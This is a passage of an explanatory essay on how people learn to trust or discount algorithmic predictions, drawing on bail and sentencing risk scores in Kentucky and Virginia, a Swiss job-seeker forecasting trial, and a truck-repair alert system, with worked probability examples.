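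The nurse can correct for this by asking how many falls to expect after precautions. She would expect 10 falls per 100 flagged patients if the program is good and 2.5 if it is useless, so seeing 10 is strong evidence that the program is good. But this requires knowing how well the precautions work. However many flagged patients she observes, she can't distinguish a good program with effective precautions from a useless program with ineffective ones, because both lead her to expect 10 falls per 100.

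The hospital can learn about the program's accuracy from the unflagged patients, because they receive no extra care. If the program flags a tenth of all patients, about 6.7% of the unflagged patients will fall if the program is good, and 10% if it is useless. The hospital can compare the fall rate among unflagged patients with its overall fall rate before the program arrived, as long as nothing else has changed.

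Decisions can also make a bad prediction look good. A program may wrongly forecast that a patient has two months to live. If the doctor then offers only palliative care, the patient may die within two months, and the doctor will trust the program more. A lender who charges higher interest to applicants the program rates as risky may cause some of the predicted defaults. If developers retrain the program on these records, it can learn the same false lessons as the people evaluating it.

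### Checking a random sample

Huseyin Gurkan's advice, reported by ESMT Berlin, is to learn from machines "constantly, not just selectively". The most direct way to do this is to find out what happened in a random selection of the cases whose outcomes would normally go unrecorded, so that those selected represent the rest.

The burden of extra testing depends on which untested patients the hospital samples. Among 1,000 patients like the 100 in the first table, doctors would leave 80 flagged patients untested. Testing half of them would take 40 extra biopsies and find about 20 illnesses, so these tests would be worth doing even if nobody learned anything from them. But fewer than 3% of the 750 patients who were neither flagged nor tested would be ill. To show reliably that the rate is below 5%, the hospital would need about 580 biopsies, nearly all on healthy people. Following these patients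 through medical records, as the Swedish mammography trial did for cancers that appeared between screenings, would be less burdensome, but it can take years and some illnesses will never surface.

A lender can get the information by giving up some profit. In the lending example, suppose the lender approves a random one in 20 of the applicants whom the worse program rejects. For every 1,000 applicants, the lender makes 19 extra loans, of which 12 are repaid and 7 default. This reduces the lender's total profit, which equals the profit on 380 good loans, by the profit on nine.

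However, the lender must weight each random loan by 20, because it stands for 20 rejected applicants. The program's approved applicants add about 75 to the log odds that the program is better. Adding the 19 extra results without weighting them lowers this to 63, so the lender still becomes more confident that the program is better, which is false. With the weighting, the extra results subtract about 228, and the lender reaches the correct conclusion. An organisation can do this calculation centrally, but an individual evaluator who sees a few unusual cases among hundreds of ordinary ones probably won't.

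Random checks are hardest to justify when other people bear the risk. A court could hardly release defendants at random if judges think they are dangerous, although it might do so in borderline cases. Random checks also don't solve the problem of the falls. To solve it, the hospital would have to vary the precautions themselves, and withholding them from high-risk patients is usually unacceptable.

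### Judging the case first

If an organisation asks evaluators to record their own judgment before they see the prediction, it can tell when they disagreed with the algorithm and how they would have decided without it. If evaluators also act on their own judgment for a trial period and compare it with the algorithm's predictions afterwards, they are in the same position as the self-reliant doctor in the model, who always learns the truth.

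In the biopsy example, if the program is better, a doctor who starts out 50% sure of this would need a trial of about 80 patients to become 95% sure. During the trial, the doctor would miss one or two more illnesses than the program would have and order about six more needless biopsies. If the program were worse, the trial would spare patients about as much harm. A real trial would have to be much longer if the program were only slightly better than the doctor.

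Recording judgments may also improve the decisions themselves. Fogliato and colleagues cite one study in which it reduced excessive reliance on an AI and another in which it made people's predictions more accurate. But it takes time. Their own participants spent 40 to 45 seconds on each first judgment. At that rate, an evaluator with 60 cases a day would need up to 45 minutes, although they would have done some of that thinking anyway. The records alone do not supply the missing outcomes.

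### Auditing past cases

Auditors run the algorithm on old cases and compare its predictions with what happened. This puts no new patients or borrowers at risk and can cover far more cases than one evaluator will ever see. The auditors need staff time, access to confidential records, and cases that the developers did not use for training.

The old records usually have the same gaps, though. An audit of the 17 tested patients in the first table would give an accuracy of 65%, but the true accuracy is 88%. A hospital can fill some gaps if some of its doctors test many more patients than others do, and if patients see one kind of doctor or the other more or less by chance. The thorough doctors' results then show what the others would have found if they had tested more. This method requires many patients, and there are still no results for patients whom even the most thorough doctor would send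 home without a test. Audits also become dated when the population or the treatment changes, and past precautions will have altered the recorded outcomes.

An audit changes decisions only if evaluators take notice of it. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, participants took notice when they saw the model's overall accuracy. If anything, those who had disagreed more with an 80% accurate model then relied on it more, perhaps because they had begun to doubt themselves. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found that people deciding whether to adopt an AI's guess in a lie-detection task relied on their own expectations of its accuracy when they weren't told the real figure. Learning that the AI was less accurate than they had expected made them rely on it less, while a figure that matched their expectations didn't change their reliance. Participants stated their expectations at the end, so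 their earlier choices may have influenced their answers. If the finding holds for professionals, an audit will affect decisions most where evaluators were most mistaken about the algorithm.

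## Why did judges' use of risk scores fade after adoption?

Researchers have followed judges in Kentucky and Virginia for several years after their courts adopted risk scores. In both states, decisions changed soon after adoption and then moved part of the way back. The judges may have slowly lost faith in the algorithm, but their decisions alone can't establish that, because a judge can follow or ignore a score whether or not they believe it.

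### Kentucky

In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and describes the case. The judge decides in a few minutes whether to release the defendant without money bail. By early 2011, officers had a formula that added up points for things like missed hearings and pending cases and rated each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. They did not have to mention the rating to the judge. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the rating and recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

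*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) traced the effects in data on more than a million criminal cases. In the months after the law, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

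The share of defendants who were free before trial rose only slightly, probably in part because many of those who no longer had to pay for their release would have found the money anyway. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased.

That increase doesn't show that the formula was wrong. If a judge releases five more defendants out of every 100, and each has a 20% chance of missing a hearing, the judge should expect one more missed hearing. But the officers gave judges only a risk level, not a probability, so a judge could not tell whether there were more extra missed hearings than the formula predicted.

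### Virginia

Virginia introduced its score for a different decision, sentencing. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud if the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The score used facts such as age, employment and criminal record to predict whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years. The state wanted to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of jail or prison, or at least give them shorter terms. For these defendants, the box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked on the judge's cover sheet.

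In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff for the box with those who scored just above it. The two groups pose almost the same risk, so a sudden difference in their sentences must come from the box. Those just above the cutoff were six percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

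Sentences also changed for defendants whose scores were further from the cutoff. They became about 7% shorter for the lowest-risk fifth of defendants and 10% longer for the highest-risk fifth. Judges seem to have treated an empty box as a reason for a harsher sentence, although the state had introduced the score only to encourage leniency. The overall incarceration rate did not change.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell, although locking up riskier people in place of safer ones should have reduced it. In their main estimate, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. When they measured reoffending in 15 other ways, few of the effects were statistically significant. They found weak signs of fewer new charges after five to seven years, but sentences in that sample may also have become slightly longer, which could have reduced crime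 even without better predictions.

The difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years. It was smaller from July 2003 to June 2005, and in most later periods it could not be distinguished from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received an alternative punishment fell more gradually, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

The difference at the cutoff is an imperfect measure of how much judges used the score, because they could also find the exact score a few pages behind the cover sheet. A judge who began reading that score instead of looking at the box would treat defendants just above and just below the cutoff almost identically, while using the score more carefully than before. But that judge would presumably still have given most low-risk defendants alternative punishments, so the fall in those punishments suggests that judges did use the score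 less.

### Did judges learn that the scores added little?

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have tried the score and not found it useful. If so, their opinion of the algorithm fell, perhaps rightly. The score explained less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended, although among defendants who were not locked up, the tenth rated riskiest reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than the tenth rated safest. The researchers' more complex formula did no better. Judges also already knew much of the information used to calculate the score, such as the defendant's age, job and record.

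However, judges can hardly have learned this from outcomes. Suppose 10% of low-risk defendants reoffend within three years, compared with 15% of the others. By the usual statistical conventions, a judge would need to follow about 700 people in each group for three years to detect the difference reliably. The response to the box had shrunk by June 2005, before even the first defendants scored under the statewide system had been followed that long.

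A judge who had lost faith in the score by then must have had some other reason. A few early failures might have been enough, although they would be poor evidence. The judge might also have noticed that the score often disagreed with their own view, or that the worksheet repeated facts they had already considered. A judge can notice this repetition within a few cases, and it is a much better reason to pay less attention to the score.

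In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% said they relied mainly on experience. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". These answers are some evidence of what judges believed, but a single survey cannot show whether these judges trusted the score more at first. Some may have been sceptical from the start and followed it for a while anyway.

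### Leniency to the young

Judges also have aims in sentencing that a risk score does not measure. In Virginia's formula, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous terms in adult jails or prisons added only nine. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less responsible for their actions.

Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely to receive an alternative punishment than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the guidelines. This gap appeared whether or not the box was ticked. Overall, judges granted alternatives in 44% of cases with a tick and 16% of those without. Judges were also more lenient with women and unemployed people.

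After judges began receiving risk scores, defendants under 23 became four percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

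This makes it hard to infer judges' beliefs from their sentences. A judge may raise their estimate exactly as far as the Bayesian benchmark requires, accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend, and still choose probation. From the sentence alone, the judge would seem to have ignored the score.

The researchers checked whether judges departed from the score because they had better information about risk. They found no link between these departures and the risk their own formula predicted. But their formula used much the same kinds of facts as the official one, so the check could not detect anything a judge learned by watching the defendant in court.

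Leniency toward young defendants is a good explanation of why judges never followed the score closely, but it is weaker at explaining why they followed it less over time. Judges presumably felt the same way about young defendants in 2002. Leniency would explain the decline only if judges took a year or two to notice how heavily the score counted youth, or if they at first followed the score against their own inclinations.

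### Following a recommendation without believing it

Kentucky's law gave judges a recommendation as well as a prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the two effects using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the formula did not change. The recommendation applied only to low- and moderate-risk defendants, who were 90% of the total. Their rate of release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to high-risk cases. Judges still went against the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered.

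Some of this increase could have come from the information in the risk level, because the law also made judges consider it. Albright estimated how often they had already been doing so by comparing cases on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. The recommendation is the same on both sides, so any sudden difference at the boundary should come from the label. The difference was about eight points before the law and ten after it, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. The 80% is a rough estimate because the two-point change is uncertain.

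At the boundary between moderate and high risk, the recommendation changes too. Before the law, defendants just below this boundary were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is large given that 16% of defendants just above the boundary avoided money bail. After allowing for cases in which the risk level was new to the judge, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% near this boundary.

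A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only minor charges and had no missed hearings, pending cases, convictions or other risk factors. A judge learns nothing new from a "low risk" label on such people, yet they too became about 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In the model, a judge who releases someone without money bail takes the blame if that person commits a crime or misses a hearing. A judge who demands money avoids that blame but may keep someone in jail who can't pay. The judge therefore demands money when:

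chance that the defendant can't pay × cost to the judge of jailing them < chance of misconduct × blame

Suppose that half of defendants can't pay bail, and that a judge considers being blamed for misconduct after a lenient decision four times as bad as jailing someone. The judge will require bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 0.5/4, or 12.5%. If the judge can point out that the law recommended release, the blame may be only twice as bad as jailing someone, which raises the threshold to 25%. A defendant with a 20% chance of misconduct now goes home without paying, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

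Stevenson and Doleac found a similar pattern among people convicted of rape. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only extend the upper limit of the recommended sentence, but sentences fell by about 24% after it was introduced. Better information does not easily explain the drop, because the score only ranked offenders against each other and gave judges no reason to think sex offenders as a group were less dangerous. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made leniency easier to defend.

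### When departing from a recommendation is costly

A recommendation can also change decisions by making it unpleasant or laborious to choose anything else. Albright cites a 2022 model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which a recommendation changes a person's preferences as well as their beliefs. The person treats the recommendation as the default and prefers not to depart from it. For example, a doctor might follow a recommended procedure to avoid having to justify a different one.

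In the bail example, suppose the judge still loses 4 units from misconduct, but now loses an extra half unit by demanding money against the recommendation. The judge will do so only if the chance of misconduct is above (0.5 + 0.5)/4, which is again 25%. The judge's decisions are the same as with blame protection, so we can't tell from a rise in lenient decisions alone which mechanism is at work.

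In practice, judges could easily depart from the recommendations. A Kentucky judge could override one by saying a few words, such as "flight risk". In Virginia, a judge could ignore a ticked box, which recommended leniency, without giving any reason, because the normal sentence still complied with the guidelines. Judges had to give written reasons only if they went outside the guidelines, for example by giving a lighter sentence to someone whose box was empty.

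This suggests that the effect could also have faded because judges learned that nobody would object if they departed from the recommendation. They may not know this in the first months after a reform, but they do after 100 overrides without a complaint. They have then learned something true, perhaps quickly, but about their own position rather than the algorithm. Most Kentucky judges seem to have been using the risk levels before 2011, so much of what faded there was probably a response to the recommendation. Albright's data end in 2013, too early to confirm this.

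Elections can test whether incentives matter because they change the pressure on judges without changing the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in rates of pretrial misconduct. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. If the judges had come to think better of the algorithm, they would have had no reason to change back after the election. But they may simply have become harsher before the election, which would lead them to follow more recommendations to detain whatever they thought of the algorithm.

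Judges also seem to use scores for purposes other than prediction. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically to deal with competing pressures from other institutions. If judges cite scores mainly when doing so makes a decision easier to defend, their use of scores will rise and fall with those pressures, even if their opinion of the scores never changes.

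### Changes in rules and people

Risk scoring changed while researchers were measuring the decline. In June 2013, Kentucky stopped using the version that Albright studied, well before the end of the period in which Stevenson saw the effect fade. Virginia raised its cutoff by three points on 1 July 2004, so slightly riskier people also had the box ticked. That was the start of the year in which judges' response to the box first shrank. Stevenson and Doleac say the change affected too few defendants for them to evaluate, so it probably explains little of the decline, though the timing leaves some doubt.

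Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence. Staff at the state's sentencing commission reported that courts were less likely to complete the risk worksheet when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence. Some of the decline in the use of risk scores may therefore be due to prosecutors' plea negotiations.

Judges also need somewhere to send the defendants they don't incarcerate. Research that Stevenson and Doleac cite suggests that judges are more likely to spare low-risk defendants incarceration when their county offers an alternative such as mental health treatment. Garrett and Monahan (2020) discuss this idea in *Judging Risk* as the "treatment-resource hypothesis". If a county closed its treatment centre, its judges could impose fewer alternative punishments even if they trusted the score as much as before.

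Three comparisons would help distinguish these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming that the reminder contains no new facts about the score and that the audit shows the score is more useful than judges thought.

| Why use declined | Same judge, same rules, over time | After a reminder to use the score | After a favourable audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges learned that the score added little | Falls | Little change | Rises |
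| Compliance wore off | Falls | Rises, then fades again | Little change |
| Judges had other aims all along | Low from the start | Little change | Little change |
| Rules or personnel changed | Steady | Little change | Little change |

The Virginia figures combine all judges in each period, so they cannot show whether individual judges changed how they used the scores or were replaced by new judges. Researchers could use existing records to follow the same judges from year to year. A court could test reminders and audits by assigning them to randomly chosen judges. So far, the evidence favours no single explanation for both states. Fading compliance fits Kentucky best, because the recommendation had changed decisions much more than the information had. In Virginia, the timing makes it unlikely that judges learned from outcomes, but they may well have realised that the score repeated what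 they already knew.

### Were judges right to override?

Better judgment probably doesn't explain why judges stopped following the scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied bail decisions, using methods designed for outcomes that can be observed only for some defendants. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

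Random overrides do harm because they undo the algorithm's sorting by risk. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 20 of 100 defendants, who have an average 40% chance of misconduct, and releasing the other 80, who average 15%. A judge releases five of the 20 and detains five of the 80 instead. If the judge picks them at random, releasing the first five leads to 5 × 0.40 = 2 cases of misconduct on average, while detaining the other five prevents only 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. The number of people in jail stays the same, but there are 1.25 more cases of misconduct. The judge does better than the algorithm only if the five released are safer than the five detained. The judge may never find out that most of the five detentions were needless, because no one sees what detained defendants would have done if released.

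These results do not conflict with the disappointing ones from Virginia. Angelova and colleagues measured how well judges predicted misconduct before trial, which is close to what bail law requires of them. Sentencing judges also have to weigh guilt and mercy, so they may deliberately depart from the algorithm's recommendation in ways that look like bad predictions. An algorithm can also be better than most judges' overrides but add too little to what judges already know to reduce crime visibly.

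About one judge in ten did no worse than the algorithm when overriding it. Some of these judges may have noticed things about defendants that the algorithm could not use. Forcing every judge to follow the score would prevent many bad overrides, but it would also discard any useful information these judges have.

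## How did caseworkers and repair technicians respond to new predictions?

Court records show what sentence a judge chose, but not how likely the judge thought the defendant was to reoffend. Two studies of other workplaces come closer to measuring beliefs. In a Swiss employment service, researchers asked caseworkers for forecasts before and after they received an algorithm's prediction. In an American trucking fleet, researchers inferred technicians' beliefs from their repairs.

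### The trial in Fribourg

Caseworkers in the Swiss employment service decide how often to meet a job seeker, how many applications to require, whom to send on a course and when to impose a sanction. The canton of Fribourg wanted them to spot early which people were at risk of long-term unemployment and give them more help, so it tried out an algorithm that predicted how many days each new job seeker would take to find work.

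*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses 86 caseworkers and their 3,183 job seekers, who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. At the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the job seeker's motivation, self-confidence and job search, and made their own forecast. The algorithm combined the answers with official records to make its prediction. Each caseworker then saw the prediction, on a coloured "barometer", for a random half of their cases.

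Caseworkers found the questionnaire slow and repetitive, and most refused to fill it in until their supervisors made it almost compulsory.

### Small changes in the forecasts

In 1,174 cases, the caseworker gave a second forecast about three months later. Caseworkers revised their forecasts whether or not they had seen a prediction, and seeing one made only a modest difference. When they had seen a prediction of up to 90 days, their second forecasts were about 24 days lower than in similar cases where they had not seen the prediction. Second forecasts were six days lower for predictions of 91 to 180 days and three days higher for longer ones. These differences could be due to chance, although a more flexible analysis found clearer evidence that the very shortest predictions lowered forecasts.

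Caseworkers made the second forecast too late for it to show how much the prediction had first changed their forecasts. By then, they had seen how people in both halves of their cases searched for work and how employers responded. For example, a caseworker might lower a forecast by 20 days after seeing the prediction. If what they learn over the next three months makes up half of the second forecast, only 10 days of that reduction will remain.

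Another problem is that 63% of the cases have no second forecast. Caseworkers probably had little reason to make a new forecast for someone who had already found a job, and showing short predictions changed how many people found one. The cases with a second forecast may therefore differ between the two halves.

The comparison also doesn't capture anything caseworkers learned about job seekers in general. On average, caseworkers' forecasts of how long people would take to find work were 82 days too short, and the algorithm's were 65 days too short. A caseworker who noticed that the algorithm's predictions were usually longer than their own might have become more pessimistic about everyone, including people whose predictions they never saw.

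### How much was a prediction worth?

Arni and Körtner describe updating as an average:

new forecast = λ × own forecast + (1 − λ) × prediction

For a Bayesian, λ depends on how precise each forecast is. The algorithm was very imprecise. Its predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' first forecasts explained 3.3%. When the algorithm predicted 100 more days, people stayed unemployed only about four days longer, compared with 33 days longer when a caseworker did.

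The algorithm's predictions and the caseworkers' forecasts were almost unrelated, so these figures are also roughly the weights that each deserved. A caseworker who saw a prediction of 60 days instead of 160 should have lowered their forecast by about four days. In Arni and Körtner's simplest analysis, a 100-day difference in the prediction moved the second forecast by about five days. That is close to the four days the prediction deserved, so small movements here are not evidence of a mistake. However, the estimate is so uncertain that the real response could have been zero or more than three times what the prediction deserved.

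The caseworkers could not have known how weak the algorithm was. It had performed much better on the data used to build it, with an average error of 58 to 93 days depending on the group of job seekers. The canton had collected those data for only five months. Many people were still looking for work at that point, so the developers had to fill in the longer durations from older records.

About 60% of the predictions pointed in the right direction, meaning that they were longer than the caseworker's forecast when the person took longer than forecast, and shorter when the person took less time. But an algorithm can beat a coin toss on this measure without distinguishing one job seeker from another. For example, an algorithm might predict 150 days for everybody. If 80% of people with a 60-day forecast from their caseworker take longer, the algorithm will point in the right direction for 80% of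 them. If 60% of people with a 300-day forecast find work sooner, it will point in the right direction for 60% of them.

### More meetings for the people who needed them least

Arni and Körtner found a clear change in only one of the four caseworker actions they studied. When caseworkers saw a prediction of up to 90 days, they were about six percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. For longer predictions, the effect was close to zero. Sanctions, courses and required applications did not clearly change.

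This was the opposite of what the canton wanted. It also went against official guidelines, which advised meeting the most employable people at least every two months and those with slight obstacles to finding work once or twice a month.

The extra attention may have helped job seekers find work. Showing caseworkers a prediction of up to 90 days raised the job seeker's chance of finding work within three months by about 6.6 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on later earnings or on the chance of becoming unemployed again. These job seekers did not send more applications, but they may have become willing to accept lower pay.

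Caseworkers who checked the short predictions would therefore have found that more of them came true, partly because caseworkers had seen the predictions. They could have come to trust the algorithm for the wrong reason, like the lender whose high interest rates cause defaults.

### A prediction as a performance standard

Arni and Körtner explain the meetings by proposing that a prediction gives supervisors a standard for judging the caseworker. Without one, if somebody was unemployed for 120 days, a supervisor can't easily tell whether the case was hard or the caseworker did too little. If the algorithm had predicted 60 days, the caseworker would have to explain the difference.

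In a simple version of their model, the caseworker wants to keep the expected duration within the predicted one. The share of the duration that extra effort must remove is then:

required reduction = 1 − predicted duration / duration the caseworker expects without extra effort

If the prediction is 60 days and the caseworker expects 75, they need to shorten the search by 20% to meet the standard, and an extra meeting might achieve that. If they expect 200 days instead, they would need to shorten it by 70%, so they may decide they will miss the standard whatever they do. If the prediction is 180 days and they expect 75, they expect to meet the standard without doing anything. Caseworkers should therefore make the most extra effort when both forecasts are short.

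The next table shows how much seeing the prediction changed the chance of a second meeting within 30 days, in percentage points, calculated from Arni and Körtner's estimates.

| Caseworker's own forecast | Prediction up to 90 days | Prediction of 91–180 days | Prediction over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +12.9 | +5.5 | −3.6 |
| 91–180 days | 0.0 | −7.0 | −0.5 |
| Over 180 days | +5.9 | −2.2 | +0.4 |

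The largest effect occurs where the model implies it should, but the rest of the table fits the model less well. Caseworkers who expected a long search responded more to a short prediction than those who expected a medium search, although the standard should have seemed harder for them to reach. Those who expected a short search also held more meetings after a medium prediction, even though it set an easy standard. Dividing the cases into nine groups makes each figure uncertain, so these exceptions and part of the 12.9 effect may be noise.

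### Other explanations for the meetings

An alternative is cream-skimming, or concentrating on easy cases because they produce good results. Swiss employment offices are under pressure to show good results. Half of their performance index depends on how many days of benefits they pay, and most supervisors check the index at least monthly. In a survey, 23% of caseworkers had written targets linked to the index, and another 57% had supervisors who discussed performance with them informally.

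But caseworkers who wanted easy cases could already use their own forecasts to find them. In the half of cases where they saw no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly. This is good evidence against simple cream-skimming. Caseworkers might still be cream-skimming in a subtler way if they don't trust their own forecasts enough to act on them until the algorithm agrees, which would also produce the 12.9.

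Caseworkers may also have thought that early meetings help employable people most. If so, they were using the prediction sensibly, though not as the canton intended. The faster exits from unemployment suggest they might have been right, but Arni and Körtner have no data on whom caseworkers thought they could help.

Protection from blame does not explain the caseworkers' response well, though it may explain why Kentucky's judges followed a recommendation. The algorithm gave caseworkers no recommendation to cite in their defence, and a prediction of a short search exposed them to more blame if the search turned out to be long.

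The performance standard is a plausible explanation, but the trial did not test it directly. Arni and Körtner assume that supervisors take the predictions into account, and all caseworkers were under the same arrangement. An employment service could test the explanation by telling caseworkers that supervisors will see the predictions for only a random half of cases. If it is right, the extra meetings should mostly disappear in the other half.

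### Truck repairs before and after an alert system

*Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) studied technicians who each maintain 30 to 60 heavy trucks for a large American manufacturer. A truck typically produces about 4,000 sensor measurements and ten fault codes a day, most of which do not indicate a serious problem. In March 2020, the company bought a tool that raises an alert when these data suggest that a part is likely to fail.

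In principle, technicians could have worked out everything in the alerts from the same data, so their information overlapped with the algorithm's even more than the radiologists' did with their AI's. But nobody can read 4,000 measurements a day for each of 30 trucks, so a technician could still learn a lot from an alert.

Harris and Yellen compared 4,406 truck-weeks from the six months before the tool arrived with 16,925 from March 2021 to November 2022. They have no data on the first year of use.

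High-severity alerts came before 21.4% of breakdowns but appeared in only 2.3% of weeks without a breakdown, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 9. Since a truck has about a 1.5% chance of breaking down in a given week, an alert should raise the estimated risk to about 12%. The real risk is somewhat higher, because some alerts lead to repairs that prevent a breakdown.

Technicians responded to the alerts, but only 36.6% of high-severity alerts led to a repair in the same week. An alert raised the chance of a repair that week by 26 percentage points. Before the tool was introduced, the chance was already eight points higher in weeks when the data would have triggered an alert, so technicians had been spotting some of these problems themselves. The 18-point difference is large compared with the usual weekly repair rate of 10.5%.

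Technicians may not have been under-responding when they ignored nearly two-thirds of the alerts. Harris and Yellen estimate that in the later period a repair was worthwhile, on average, if the risk of a breakdown was above 11.5%. A typical alert puts a truck's risk only slightly above that threshold, so a technician with a full workshop or no spare parts has good reason to wait.

Overall, technicians made about as many repairs as before, and about as many trucks broke down. The average cost of labour and parts for a repair rose by $128, or about a fifth, partly because of the pandemic. A simple comparison of the two periods therefore can't isolate the tool's effect.

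### Working out beliefs from repairs

Nobody asked the technicians how likely they thought a breakdown was. Harris and Yellen inferred it by assuming that a technician repairs a truck when:

perceived risk of a breakdown × cost of a breakdown > cost of a repair

Suppose a breakdown costs $5,000. If a technician repairs a truck when the repair costs $500, but doesn't repair one in the same condition when the repair would cost $600, they must think the risk of a breakdown is between 10% and 12%. The full model also accounts for a repair this week making another less necessary next week.

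A technician might repair a truck because its risk seemed high or because the repair had a low cost. To separate these explanations, the researchers assumed that a busy workshop makes repairs more costly without changing the technician's view of the truck's risk, while sensor readings change that view without changing the unobserved costs of a repair. They also assumed that technicians know nothing about a truck's risk beyond the recorded data, and that their beliefs are right on average. Because of the last assumption, the analysis cannot find that technicians generally overestimate or underestimate risk, but they can still be wrong about which trucks are at risk.

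By this method, technicians became better at telling which trucks were about to break down. When one truck was about to break down and another was not, their inferred beliefs assigned the higher risk to the right truck 60% of the time before the tool was introduced and 70% afterwards. The researchers' best statistical model was right 78% of the time. This comparison does not depend on technicians' beliefs about risk being right on average.

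### Where the savings came from

To estimate what better beliefs were worth, Harris and Yellen simulated repairs under both sets of beliefs, with costs held at their earlier level. If a breakdown cost $5,000, the tool saved $240 per truck per year. If it cost $10,000, which the company also considered realistic, the tool saved $480. This was 85% of what perfect knowledge of the risks would have saved. An earlier version of the study, which Harris presented in *Essays in Industrial Organization* in 2023, inferred beliefs with a neural network and estimated the figure at 79%. The estimate therefore seems fairly robust to the statistical method, although both versions infer beliefs from repairs.

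The company had bought the tool to catch breakdowns, but all the savings came from avoiding needless repairs. In the $5,000 version, spending on repairs fell by about $300 per truck, while breakdown costs rose by about $60. Before they had the tool, technicians overestimated the risk of a breakdown by at least ten percentage points in 2.2% of truck-weeks. Afterwards, such large overestimates almost never led to costly needless repairs. Harris and Yellen suggest that technicians took the lack of an alert as a sign that a truck was safe.

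On its own, though, the absence of a high-severity alert is weak evidence. There is no such alert in 78.6% of weeks with a breakdown and 97.7% of weeks without one, a likelihood ratio of 0.8. A technician who puts the risk at 15% should lower it only to about 12%, which would still usually justify a repair at the costs given earlier. Technicians may have learned more from seeing neither high- nor medium-severity alerts, or they may have learned from months of alerts which fault codes they could ignore.

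The technicians may also have become better at judging risk for reasons unrelated to the tool. The whole fleet got it at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and any improvement from new staff, better training or another year on the job would be counted as an effect of the tool. The random assignment in Fribourg avoids this problem.

The study estimates one set of beliefs for the whole period from March 2021, so it can't show how beliefs changed with experience either. Technicians could have learned to use the alerts in the first week or over the unobserved first year. Harris and Yellen leave differences between new and experienced technicians to future research.

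### Asking people or watching what they do

Inferring beliefs from choices has practical advantages. Harris and Yellen could use every recorded repair decision, and those decisions mattered to the technicians. In Fribourg, the researchers needed caseworkers to fill in a form they disliked, and a caseworker in a hurry can enter a number that doesn't reflect what they believe.

Inferring beliefs from actions works only if researchers know what people are trying to achieve. In Arni and Körtner's study, caseworkers held more meetings after predictions of short unemployment. The canton assumed that caseworkers spend more time on people they expect to be unemployed for longer. If Arni and Körtner had relied on that assumption instead of asking caseworkers for forecasts, they would have concluded that short predictions made caseworkers more pessimistic. The forecasts caseworkers gave became, if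 anything, more optimistic after short predictions.

The truck study could contain a similar error. In an appendix, Harris and Yellen mention that the absence of an alert may give a technician "cover" if the truck then breaks down. For example, a technician who puts the risk of a breakdown at 12% and counts a breakdown as a $5,000 loss would make a $500 repair, because the repair is worthwhile at any risk above 10%. If the absence of an alert means less blame, the technician might count a breakdown as a loss of only $4,000. That raises the threshold to 12.5%, so they would leave the truck alone. Their belief has not changed, but a researcher who still assumes a $5,000 loss would conclude that their estimate of the risk has dropped below 10%.

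Asking caseworkers for their own forecasts shows what they believe, but not why they held an extra meeting. In Fribourg, caseworkers gave their next forecast three months after the prediction appeared. Asking again immediately would have shown their first response before other information obscured it.

An organisation could combine the two methods with little extra work. If the trucking company had asked technicians for a risk estimate for a random one in every 50 truck-weeks, it would have had about 340 answers from the later period to compare with the inferred beliefs. If technicians still put the risk at 12% for trucks they had left alone after seeing no alert, the tool would have changed their worries about blame more than their beliefs.

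## Can the first months of use predict the later effects?

The truck repair study had no data on the technicians' first year with the alerts. But an organisation deciding whether to keep an algorithm usually has only the early results, and must guess what evaluators will do once they are used to the predictions.

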